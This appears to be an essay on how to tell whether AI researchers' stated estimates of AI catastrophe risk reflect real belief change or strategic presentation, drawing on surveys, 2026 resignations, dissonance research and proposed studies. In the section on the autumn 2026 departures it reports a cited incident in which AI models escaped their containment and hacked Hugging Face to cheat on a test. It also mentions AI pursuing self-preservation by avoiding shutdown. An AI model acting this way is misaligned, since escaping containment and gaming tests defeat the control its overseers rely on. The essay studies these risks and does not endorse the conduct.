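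Conference papers rarely mention extinction, so many ordinary machine-learning researchers are evidently more worried than their papers show. A weak form of the first premise therefore holds. Most of these researchers have probably never hidden their concern, since the subject had no place in their papers.

The wording of the question matters a good deal. According to Fortune (2026), the 2022 version of the survey also had a median of 5% for extinction from AI, but the median was 10% when a question put to other respondents gave humans' inability to control advanced systems as the cause. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI overall. Naming a cause seems to make extinction easier to imagine.

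Field surveyed 111 people, about two-thirds of them academics and a sixth from industry. He had written to 1,090, so nine in ten did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in safety. He recruited most of the ten or so safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. He asked people to rate their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, not to estimate a probability. Some 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A researcher who says that colleagues ought to be concerned could still privately think the risk is low.

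He also asked whether people knew certain terms, but not whether they used them. Just 21% had a fair knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. People who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (-0.23, or about 5% of the variation). Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of everyone else.

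Field concludes that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The result would look the same if worried people sought out the vocabulary, or if people picked up both the vocabulary and the worry by joining a worried community. He recorded which terms people recognised, not which ones they used, so a researcher who knows about instrumental convergence but only uses the term "distributional shift" in writing would count as familiar.

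Between two rounds of the nine statements, Field gave each participant one of four short passages to read. Three contained warnings about technology, including an extract by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and only 87 of the 111 reached the second round. Five minutes of reading doesn't seem to have much effect on the views of people who already know the field.

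### How far an hour can move a probability

On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard presenting the case that advanced AI would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. The event lasted about an hour. Kestin and Soares asked the audience before and after the event for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, using the AI Impacts wording plus an instruction to assume that companies proceed largely unimpeded. The audience chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 out of about 180 people.

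The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. How much people changed their answers depended on how much they already knew.

| Knew of the arguments beforehand | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
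| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 points |

The newcomers, who only listened to a talk, moved about three times as far as the debaters did after preparing a one-sided case. Soares both gave the talk and helped report the results, and some listeners may have felt obliged to give him a higher number. The ranges also exaggerate some changes, because any move from "40 to 60%" to the next range counts as 20 points. Even so, a researcher with no settled view could give noticeably different figures in two surveys, depending on which talk they had heard that week. If the second figure was lower, psychologists could easily mistake the drop for the result of years of self-persuasion.

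Eight of the ten self-described experts in the Harvard audience chose the same range both times. Ten people are too few to show that expertise keeps estimates stable, and these experts were not necessarily AI researchers. Most of the audience worked outside universities or had retired.

No survey here follows the same researchers for longer than one sitting, and none records the words they use in their own work.

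| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked for | Same people again? | Record of their vocabulary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | Authors of conference papers | A probability | No, separate samples | None |
| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts | Agreement with statements | Yes, minutes later | Which safety terms they knew |
| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | 89 people at a public talk | A range of probabilities | Yes, about an hour later | None |

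### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, the charity that Hendrycks runs, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives had signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. After that, a junior researcher who mentioned extinction could point to some of the most senior people in the field.

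The signatures don't show whether the signatories' beliefs were old or new. If fear of ridicule had been the main reason people kept quiet, one would expect them to speak up once the ridicule eased and say they had held their views for years. Some signatories fit that description, such as Dario Amodei, who had said in 2016 that the extreme scenarios might come eventually. But Hinton and Bengio said they had changed their minds, and Hendrycks said his estimate had quadrupled in two years.

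The signatures are also weak evidence of how likely signers think extinction is. At Harvard, 93% of the audience agreed with the same sentence before the talk, although 43% of them put the danger below 40%. Someone who thought the chance of extinction was 1% could honestly sign it, since a 1% chance of everyone dying is a good reason to make preventing it a global priority.

Anonymous surveys suggest that the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk changed what researchers said more than what they believed. AI Impacts asked researchers the same extinction question in 2022, before the statement, and in autumn 2023, after it, and the median answer was 5% both times. The two surveys had different samples, and a median can stay the same while many people change their minds. But the results show no sign of a sudden shift in belief among ordinary researchers in the months when the subject became respectable.

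By October 2023, Leahy and Gabe were telling safety researchers that they could now talk about extinction without seeming weird. Researchers who still kept quiet needed some other reason, such as wanting to keep their access to companies and officials, or a private estimate of the risk that was lower than Leahy and Gabe supposed. If years of rewording the danger had made some researchers believe in it less, they would have had nothing to announce, but neither would researchers who had never been worried, so their silence doesn't distinguish the two groups.

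### The departures of autumn 2026

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent about three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, mostly at OpenAI. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, though he still had a stake in OpenAI. His post had over 115 million views by the next day.

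Lichtenberg (2026) noted in Fortune that more senior people had said much the same as Coxon at least four times since 2023. Gizmodo reported that Coxon himself acknowledged he had not revealed any hidden beliefs held by the industry's leaders.

His own belief seems to have been partly new. In TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said he left because progress was speeding up and nobody had it under control. He cited an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of the systems meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. He also said that the world had looked very different three years earlier. But he added that it takes time to "fully internalize emotionally" that there is a decent chance of the whole thing going wrong, which sounds as if he already held the belief but had not felt it. Carol Cohn described the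 reverse among the nuclear strategists, whose attention faded.

He also told TIME that many of the colleagues who stayed agreed with him that the danger was serious, but had accepted the race as inevitable and kept working. If so, their jobs had changed what they did about the risk but not how serious they thought it was. He found OpenAI more guarded than Anthropic, because leaks at OpenAI discouraged candid discussion and made it hard to tell what executives really thought. A new employee at such a company might well defer to views that nobody sincerely holds.

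In his reply to Coxon, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that Hubinger said this on the record while still in his job. The belief was almost certainly an old one, since he had spent three years as a research fellow at MIRI before joining Anthropic. In an earlier forum post, *RSPs are pauses done right*, he had also welcomed campaigns for a pause because they built public support for regulation aimed at existential risk.

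Hubinger is some evidence that a worried person can work at a company for years and stay worried. His case doesn't test whether reframing changes beliefs, because he never seems to have adopted the milder words. He also gave only a lower bound, "above 10%", so his estimate could have fallen from 60% to 15% over those years, or risen from 11% to 60%, and he could have made the same statement.

Of the people who left or spoke out that autumn, David Robinson had the job most like reframing. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. Such reports describe dangers in a company's official language, for readers who want to know whether a product is acceptable. His case suggests that professional wording does not reliably calm the people who use it. He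 resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, arguing that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that safety needed the rigour of a nuclear plant. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that OpenAI's culture was broken. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

His argument drew on what he had seen. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays quotations from a TechCrunch report, quotes him as writing that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow in scale as the systems become more capable. This suggests that he formed or hardened his view on the job. He doesn't seem to have published a probability of catastrophe, either then or when he joined, and someone could think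 a company careless without expecting extinction.

Robinson's case shows that years of using official wording don't always moderate a person's views, but it can't show how often they do. A colleague who helped write the same reports and gradually came to see the danger as small would have had no reason to resign, and would probably still be at the company.

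## How to tell belief change from strategic presentation

Suppose two researchers who have written safety reports for years both say the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%. One used to say 30% and has slowly come to think the danger is small. The other still privately thinks 30% and is being careful about what they say. Psychologists had the same difficulty telling real belief change from presentation in the 1970s, when some began to suspect that the students in dissonance experiments had never changed their minds.

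### Were the students only saving face?

In 1971 James Tedeschi, Barry Schlenker and Thomas Bonoma proposed that the students in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment were managing impressions, giving whatever answers would make them look honest and consistent to the experimenter. A student who told a stranger for one dollar that filling trays with spools was fun, and then rated the work as dull, would in effect be admitting to having lied for a dollar. Rating the work as fairly enjoyable avoided that admission. A student paid 20 dollars had an excuse that the experimenter could see, and so could answer frankly. On this account, the experiment could have produced the same result even if no student's opinion of the work had changed.

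Experiments on attitude change usually did little to rule out strategic presentation. Schlenker, Leary and colleagues (1980), in *Self-Presentational Analysis of the Effects of Incentives on Attitude Change*, reviewed 25 experiments from 1970 to 1978 and found only seven that clearly tried to make the final ratings anonymous. Many of the others asked students to sign their names. A later review, *Distinguishing Intrapsychic From Interpersonal Motives in Psychological Theory and Research*, found that psychologists still sometimes confuse people's wish to feel consistent with their wish to get a good reaction from others.

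Jones and Sigall (1971), in *The Bogus Pipeline*, described a method meant to get honest answers from people who want to look good. The experimenter connects a person to an impressive machine and falsely says that it measures true attitudes. To make this believable, the experimenter rigs a demonstration in which the machine appears to detect opinions the person gave earlier. The experimenter then asks the person to predict the machine's next reading. Jones and Sigall assumed that "no one wants to be second-guessed by a machine", so the prediction should be honest.

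The bogus pipeline, which leads people to believe a machine can detect their real attitudes, does make them franker. *20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993) combined 31 studies and found that the method moved answers away from what sounds respectable, most of all when people had to guess the machine's output. *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity*, a meta-analysis on cigarettes, found that it also leads more people to admit to smoking frequently. But smokers know whether they smoke, whereas a student who is unsure what he thinks of the spools has no settled opinion to hide.

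In 1978 Gaes, Kalle and Tedeschi used the machine on students who had argued against brushing one's teeth. Students who filled in an ordinary questionnaire seemed to have moved towards the position they had argued, but those connected to the machine did not, and the researchers concluded that the apparent change was a pretence. Two later experiments also suggested this. In one, students' reported attitudes shifted when they thought the machine was unreliable but not when they thought it worked. In the other, reported attitudes shifted only if the experimenter seemed to belong to the university, where the students might meet him again.

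Dissonance researchers replied that people have less need to change their attitudes when they can blame their discomfort on something else, as in the 1977 experiment by Fazio and colleagues, and that a machine with electrodes could serve this purpose. Croyle and Cooper thought this had happened in their own laboratory when they recorded students' physical arousal. But the comparison between reliable and unreliable machines weakens this explanation, because both groups had a machine to blame and only one group's reported attitudes shifted.

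Schlenker and colleagues tested whether apparent belief change was impression management. They paid students 50 cents or $2.50 to prepare a speech telling younger pupils not to wear seat belts. The audience then sent each student a note that mentioned the money, and some of the notes called it a bribe. Some students gave their own view of seat belts to this audience, and others gave it anonymously to people who knew nothing about the speech. Only the students who gave their views to the audience showed a shift toward the speech's position. Among those accused of taking a bribe, the better-paid shifted more, the reverse of what Festinger and Carlsmith had found. Someone who took $2.50 to say something dangerous has more to justify than someone who took 50 cents, and the best justification is to claim to have partly agreed with it already.

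Other experiments are harder to put down to saving face. Harmon-Jones, Brehm and colleagues (1996), in *Evidence That the Production of Aversive Consequences Is Not Necessary*, had people write a sentence saying that they liked a nasty drink and then throw the paper away. Those who had felt free to refuse rated the drink higher than those who had not, although nobody would ever read the sentence. Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, asked patients with amnesia to choose between art prints. The patients came to prefer what they had chosen about as much as other people do, without remembering the choice, and people can hardly be defending a choice they don't remember. (Keith Chen and Jane Risen later pointed out that experiments of this type can produce an apparent change where there is none, because people's first rankings are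 imprecise.)

In *Impression Management Concerns Governing Reactions to a Faulty Decision* (Forsyth, Riess and Schlenker, 1977), 212 students spent 20 minutes writing random digits. Beforehand, an experimenter who was either pleasant or rude mentioned that she found the task interesting or boring. Students' ratings followed the pleasant experimenter's opinion but not the rude one's, whether or not the students signed the form. Forsyth and colleagues interpreted the large effect of the experimenter's manner as support for impression management, but it fits a real change in the students' opinions at least as well. If students were only flattering her, anonymity should have reduced the flattery, unless they doubted that a form they handed back in the same room was anonymous.

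The test in 39 laboratories gives little support to either side. Impression management theory also predicts that students who were free to refuse to write an essay will shift more than students who were ordered to write one, because anyone can see that an order is an excuse. Vaidis and colleagues found no such difference.

Schlenker and colleagues thought that attitude change was sometimes real. They suggested that people come to believe a public account if it is close enough to their own view that they don't have to call it a lie, especially if a knowledgeable audience accepts it. Arguments against seat belts or toothbrushing are too far from what anyone thinks for this to happen. The researchers' experiments didn't test this hypothesis, but it fits the robustness abstract, which is true, so its author doesn't have to call it a lie, and which expert reviewers accept.

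### Ways of reaching a private estimate

AI researchers are unlikely to believe that a machine can read their opinions, and they would not take part again in a survey that had deceived them. Survey researchers have more honest methods and could try all of them when asking about AI catastrophe.

The easiest method is an anonymous survey, because a researcher who fills in an unsigned form has no reviewer to please. But AI safety is a small field, and a form that asks for employer, job title and years of experience may identify the person anyway. Anonymity also leaves collective motives in place. Someone who wants regulation can write 40% to raise the average, and someone who is tired of headlines about extinction can write 0.1% to lower it. Jones and Sigall also pointed out that people lose nothing by answering a questionnaire carelessly.

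A list experiment hides each person's answer in a count. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I reviewed more than ten papers this year" and "I have worked outside computer science". They report how many are true of them, but not which. The other half do the same with those four statements and a fifth, "I think there is more than a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe". If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.5, the difference of 0.4 implies that 40% of respondents hold the view in the fifth statement.

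A list experiment gives an imprecise estimate. Suppose it puts the share of researchers who hold a view at 40%, with 250 people in each group and counts that have a standard deviation of 1. The margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(1/250 + 1/250), or about 0.175, so the true share could be anywhere from about 22% to 58%. If 25% of researchers admit to the view when asked directly, the 15-point gap is smaller than the margin, and we couldn't conclude with confidence that anyone was hiding the view. Detecting a gap of that size four times out of five would take about 700 people in each group. The method also fails to conceal the view of anyone who agrees with all five statements, because a count of five reveals it. And because the method estimates only a share for the whole group, it can't identify which researchers' estimates of AI risk have fallen.

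Randomised response protects respondents by mixing random answers with truthful ones. Each respondent rolls a die in private, says yes on a one, says no on a six, and answers truthfully on anything else. If 40% hold the view, then 1/6 + (4/6 × 40%), or about 43%, will say yes, and analysts can work backwards from the 43%. With 500 people the margin of error is about 6.5 points, much smaller than a list experiment's with the same number. But AI researchers will notice that the protection is only partial. An employer who hears a yes should raise the probability that this employee holds the view from 40% to about 77%. Some people who roll a one will refuse to say yes, which makes the estimate too low.

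Researchers can pay people for accurate forecasts, as the debating study did. Nobody could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, so the questions have to concern something nearer, such as whether an AI system will cause a billion dollars of damage against its operators' instructions by 2028. Two researchers can agree about that and still disagree about catastrophe. One might even think that an expensive accident would make catastrophe less likely, because it would prompt governments to act. The debating study's scoring rule also barely penalizes small misstatements, such as reporting 1% instead of 5%. A logarithmic rule penalizes such answers more heavily if the event happens, but it still wouldn't work for extinction.

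The psychologist Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" scores answers without waiting to see whether the event happens. Respondents give their own answer and guess how common each answer will be, and an answer scores higher if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Under Prelec's assumptions, respondents maximize their expected score by answering honestly. The method needs many respondents who trust the scoring, and it rewards sincerity, so a researcher who had talked themselves into sincerely believing a 5% risk estimate would still score well.

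A bet can test a researcher's private beliefs about extinction if the worried person gets the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. If banks lend at 4% a year, $1,000 borrowed today costs $1,480 to repay in ten years. A researcher who expects a 30% chance of extinction by then sees only a 70% chance of having to repay, and should be willing to promise up to $1,480/0.7, or about $2,100, for $1,000 now. Someone who won't promise $1,600 probably puts the risk below 8%. But people also take such bets because banks won't lend to them or because they want to advertise their conviction. The lender may reasonably doubt that anyone will pay in ten years.

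The most natural test is whether researchers make sacrifices for their stated beliefs, such as giving up a career. Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares, which makes it hard to think his worry was for show. But as Jones and Sigall wrote, any act can have several motives, which makes it hard to infer beliefs from behaviour. A researcher may leave a laboratory because of fear, exhaustion, a quarrel or another job offer. Nor does staying show that a researcher thinks the risk is low. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 40% may stay because she thinks she can help, while someone who puts it at 5% may leave because he thinks even that chance is outrageous to take. The choice can also change the belief, since someone who has given up a salary over the risk of extinction has a strong reason to go on thinking it likely.

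### What each explanation predicts

Knowing exactly what a researcher believes today would not show how they came to believe it. We can only tell the explanations apart where they predict different things. The table applies six tests to a researcher whose stated estimate has fallen from 30% to 5%, except in the last row, where the estimate is a group's average.

| Explanation | Anonymous form instead of a signed one | New audience | Plain speech becomes cheap | Leaving the job | Reasons given | Same people followed for years |
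|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic presentation | Higher figure | Changes at once | Rises at once | Rises at once | Tactics, if speaking frankly | Signed figures fall, private ones don't |
| Self-persuasion | Still 5% | Drifts over months | Little change | Rises slowly, if at all | Evidence, sincerely | Private figures fall most in those who use mild words |
| Warranted updating | Still 5% | No change | No change | No change | Evidence that also moves outsiders | Falls after the evidence, whatever the vocabulary |
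| Deference | Still 5% | Moves towards new colleagues | Rises if colleagues speak up | Moves towards new colleagues | Other people's opinions | Follows what colleagues say |
| Change of meaning | Still 5% | Changes with local usage | No change | Changes with local usage | Reasons about a different danger | Steady if the question names the event |
| Fading attention | Still 5%, if quick | Rises if the subject comes up | Rises if people discuss it | Rises with time to think | Few at first, then the old ones | Quick answers fall, considered ones don't |
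| Selection | Average unchanged | Different people answer | Worried people join or return | Average falls as worried people go | Nobody reports a change of mind | Individuals steady, average falls |

A few results would nearly settle the matter. If the same person answers the same question in the same week with 5% on a signed form and 30% on an anonymous one, strategic presentation is by far the best explanation. If each person's estimate holds steady while the group's average falls, the cause is selection, meaning a change in who is in the group. If the question defines the event precisely and people have an hour to think, changed meanings and fading attention become much less likely explanations.

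Matching answers on named and anonymous forms are far less useful than differing ones. A researcher who puts AI risk at 5% on both could have persuaded herself, learned something, deferred to colleagues, or started using "risk" in another sense after she changed jobs. An anonymous form can reveal only what someone is holding back, so it can't detect self-persuasion.

Changes in researchers' circumstances are less informative than they seem. The 2023 statement on extinction made it easier to speak plainly, so a researcher who announced a high risk estimate that summer might have been hiding it for years. But they might also have just learned what Hinton and Bengio thought and deferred to them. Leaving a job is similarly ambiguous. An estimate that jumps within a day of resignation suggests that the earlier one was insincere, but one that climbs over six months could reflect a fading shared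 reality with former colleagues, the influence of new and more worried colleagues, or six months of bad news about AI.

The reasons researchers give for a change of view are the weakest evidence of all, since a researcher who has persuaded herself can cite evidence too. Lieberman and colleagues proposed that behaviour can change attitudes fairly automatically, without any conscious memory of the behaviour. If so, even an honest researcher may be unable to report that the vocabulary changed her view. Interviewers could still collect the reasons and show them, unlabelled, to people who had never used either vocabulary. Reasons that also lower these people's estimates of AI risk are more likely to be what lowered the researcher's.

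A separate test for deference is to show researchers the results of an anonymous survey in which their colleagues report more worry than they express publicly. Researchers who had deferred to their colleagues' public estimates should raise their own at once. Those who spent years working out why the danger is small should revise less, because they have other reasons for their view.

That leaves self-persuasion and warranted updating, which predict the same result in most columns. They differ over whether vocabulary affects beliefs among people who have seen the same evidence. Comparing researchers by the vocabulary they choose can't settle this, because those who were already becoming less worried may be more likely to choose mild terms. Assigning vocabulary to researchers would avoid this problem.

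### Assigning the vocabulary at random

The delivery agent would suit such an experiment. Two weeks before writing, every participant would give a probability for a precisely worded catastrophe. Everyone would then receive the same results and write an abstract and a one-page introduction, with a random half using the vocabulary of robustness and the rest using the vocabulary of catastrophic risk. They would give the probability again, anonymously, a day after writing and a month after.

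The earlier measurement matters because, without it, a gap between two groups could mean either that one moved towards what it wrote or that the other moved away from what it wrote. Vaidis and colleagues chose to repeat an experiment that had an earlier measurement for the same reason. A third group, writing about something else, would make it possible to tell which vocabulary changed beliefs. If belief in AI risk rose among the catastrophe writers while the robustness writers matched the third group, only the alarming wording would have had an effect.

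The number of researchers needed depends on the size of the effect. A reasonable starting point is d = 0.26, the gap found across 39 laboratories between arguing for a policy and writing about something else. A study's chance of detecting a real effect is called its power, and statisticians usually aim for 80%. That requires about 15.7 divided by d² people in each of two equal groups, which is 233 here, or 466 in total for the main comparison. A study with 111 people in total, the number who answered Field's survey, would have a power of about 28%.

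The assumed effect size could be too high or too low. An abstract about robustness makes a weaker claim than the students' essays did, so the effect may be smaller, and if it were half as large, each group would need about 930 people. On the other hand, the two vocabularies might shift beliefs in opposite directions and widen the gap, as the two sides of a debating motion did. Adjusting for each participant's earlier estimate would also reduce the sample needed. If estimates made two weeks apart correlate at 0.8, the study needs only 36% as many people, or about 84 per group, and 111 people in total would give a power of about 63%.

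Making every answer anonymous requires fewer participants than having half of each group sign their answers, and the claim about reframing concerns anonymous answers. Comparing signed with anonymous answers could settle the impression-management dispute in the same study, but if the vocabulary moved signed answers by 0.26 and anonymous ones not at all, showing that the two effects differ would take about 1,860 people, before any reduction from using the earlier estimates.

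Recruiting even 466 researchers would be hard. If people responded and completed the second round at the same rates as in Field's survey, the experiment would have to contact nearly 6,000 to get 466 complete sets of answers, and an hour of writing is a bigger request than a short questionnaire. AI Impacts has surveyed thousands, so there are enough researchers to contact, but those who agreed would probably already be interested in the subject. Some would also refuse to use their assigned vocabulary. If worried researchers dropped out of the robustness group, the rest of the group would seem less worried even if nobody's beliefs had changed. The experimenters would therefore have to keep asking those who refused for their estimates, and analyze everyone as part of their assigned group.

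Participants might also guess the hypothesis, since AI researchers have read about experiments like this one. Telling them beforehand that the study is about "how researchers describe results" would be true but incomplete, and the experimenters would owe them a full explanation afterwards. If the claim is right, the experiment also raises an ethical problem, because it shifts people's beliefs about a serious danger without giving them a good reason to change their minds. The shift from one abstract is likely to be small and brief, and the explanation might undo some of it. Assigning vocabularies to people's actual papers for a year would be a better test but much harder to defend, because reviewers and hiring committees would respond to the wording and the participants would bear the consequences.

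### What one session says about years

A positive result would show that researchers' choice of words can change their own estimates of AI risk, which no experiment on AI researchers has shown. It wouldn't show that the change lasts. The follow-up after a month would help, but it would cover only a small part of a researcher's career.

A negative result would be even less informative. In the invented example of a researcher who goes from 20% to 5% over 100 presentations, the first presentation lowers her log-odds by only 0.025. If researchers' log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, detecting that effect (d = 0.017) would take more than 56,000 people per group. The drift that worries people could therefore be real and still be undetectable in any single session that anyone could run. With 233 people per group, finding nothing would rule out only shifts larger than about 0.18 standard deviations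 per abstract, and a shift of that size would be startling.

Several sessions would be a better test than one. Participants could write a short piece about a different result each week for eight weeks, and give their estimates before the first piece and a month after the last. If the shifts add up, the gap in estimates between the vocabularies should be much wider than after one piece. If it isn't, either the shifts fade between sessions or the first few pieces produce nearly all of the change.

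### Following doctoral students for five years

The remaining way to study change over several years is to follow the same people for that long. A study could recruit 400 first-year doctoral students in machine learning, many of whom have no settled view of catastrophe, and ask them privately at the start and end of the study how likely they think the same catastrophe is. It would also collect everything they wrote for others in between, including papers, grant applications and forum posts, and people who didn't know the students' estimates would classify the wording. Students would also name the colleagues whose judgement they trusted and say how confident they were in their estimates.

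The order in which a student's beliefs and vocabulary change would be as informative as the final gap. If her risk estimate falls in the second year and her vocabulary changes in the third, the new vocabulary cannot explain the fall. If her vocabulary changes first, she may have persuaded herself by using it, but other changes that came with joining the laboratory could also explain the fall. Many students join a group whose supervisor has written about robustness for a decade, so their vocabulary, colleagues, funding and reading list all change together.

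A partial remedy is to offer a random half of the students a yearly workshop in which they write a paragraph, for their own files, on what their latest result implies about catastrophic risk. Those students would keep thinking about that risk while writing the same mild papers as everybody else. If their risk estimates held steady while the other students' fell, the likely cause of the fall would be not writing about the subject. The workshop might itself raise estimates, since students might think of more reasons for alarm than for calm, so the instructions would have to ask for both.

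Asking researchers for estimates every year could reduce the drift the study is meant to measure, since the Colorado experiments and Bem's theory both suggest that recording or recalling an earlier view protects it. One solution is to question a random half every year and the rest only at the beginning and end. If the half questioned annually drifted less, researchers would have a simple way to protect their own estimates.

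If 15% of participants dropped out each year, only 177 of the 400 would remain after five years. With half of those in each vocabulary group, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 0.42 standard deviations. On the earlier assumption, that corresponds to one group staying at 20% while the other falls to about 12%. The study would probably miss a fall to 17%. If 5% dropped out each year, about 310 would remain. The most worried participants may well be the ones who leave, so the study would have to keep following students who quit the field and pay them for taking part.

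Confidentiality is harder to protect in a five-year study than in a single afternoon's, because the study needs a key linking each student to earlier answers. A leaked 40% estimate of extinction risk could embarrass someone applying to a laboratory that dislikes talk of extinction, and a leaked 0.1% could embarrass an applicant elsewhere. Supervisors should not know who has enrolled, and somebody outside the university should hold the key. Students would also have to trust these protections, because those who don't will give the strategic answers the study is designed to see past.

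Funding could also bias the study. An AI company would like to learn that its employees are right to be calm, and a charity that funds work on extinction would like to learn that they are wrong. Before recruiting any students, researchers from both camps could agree on the questions, the coding of the vocabulary and the analysis, and write down what each side would accept as evidence that it was wrong.
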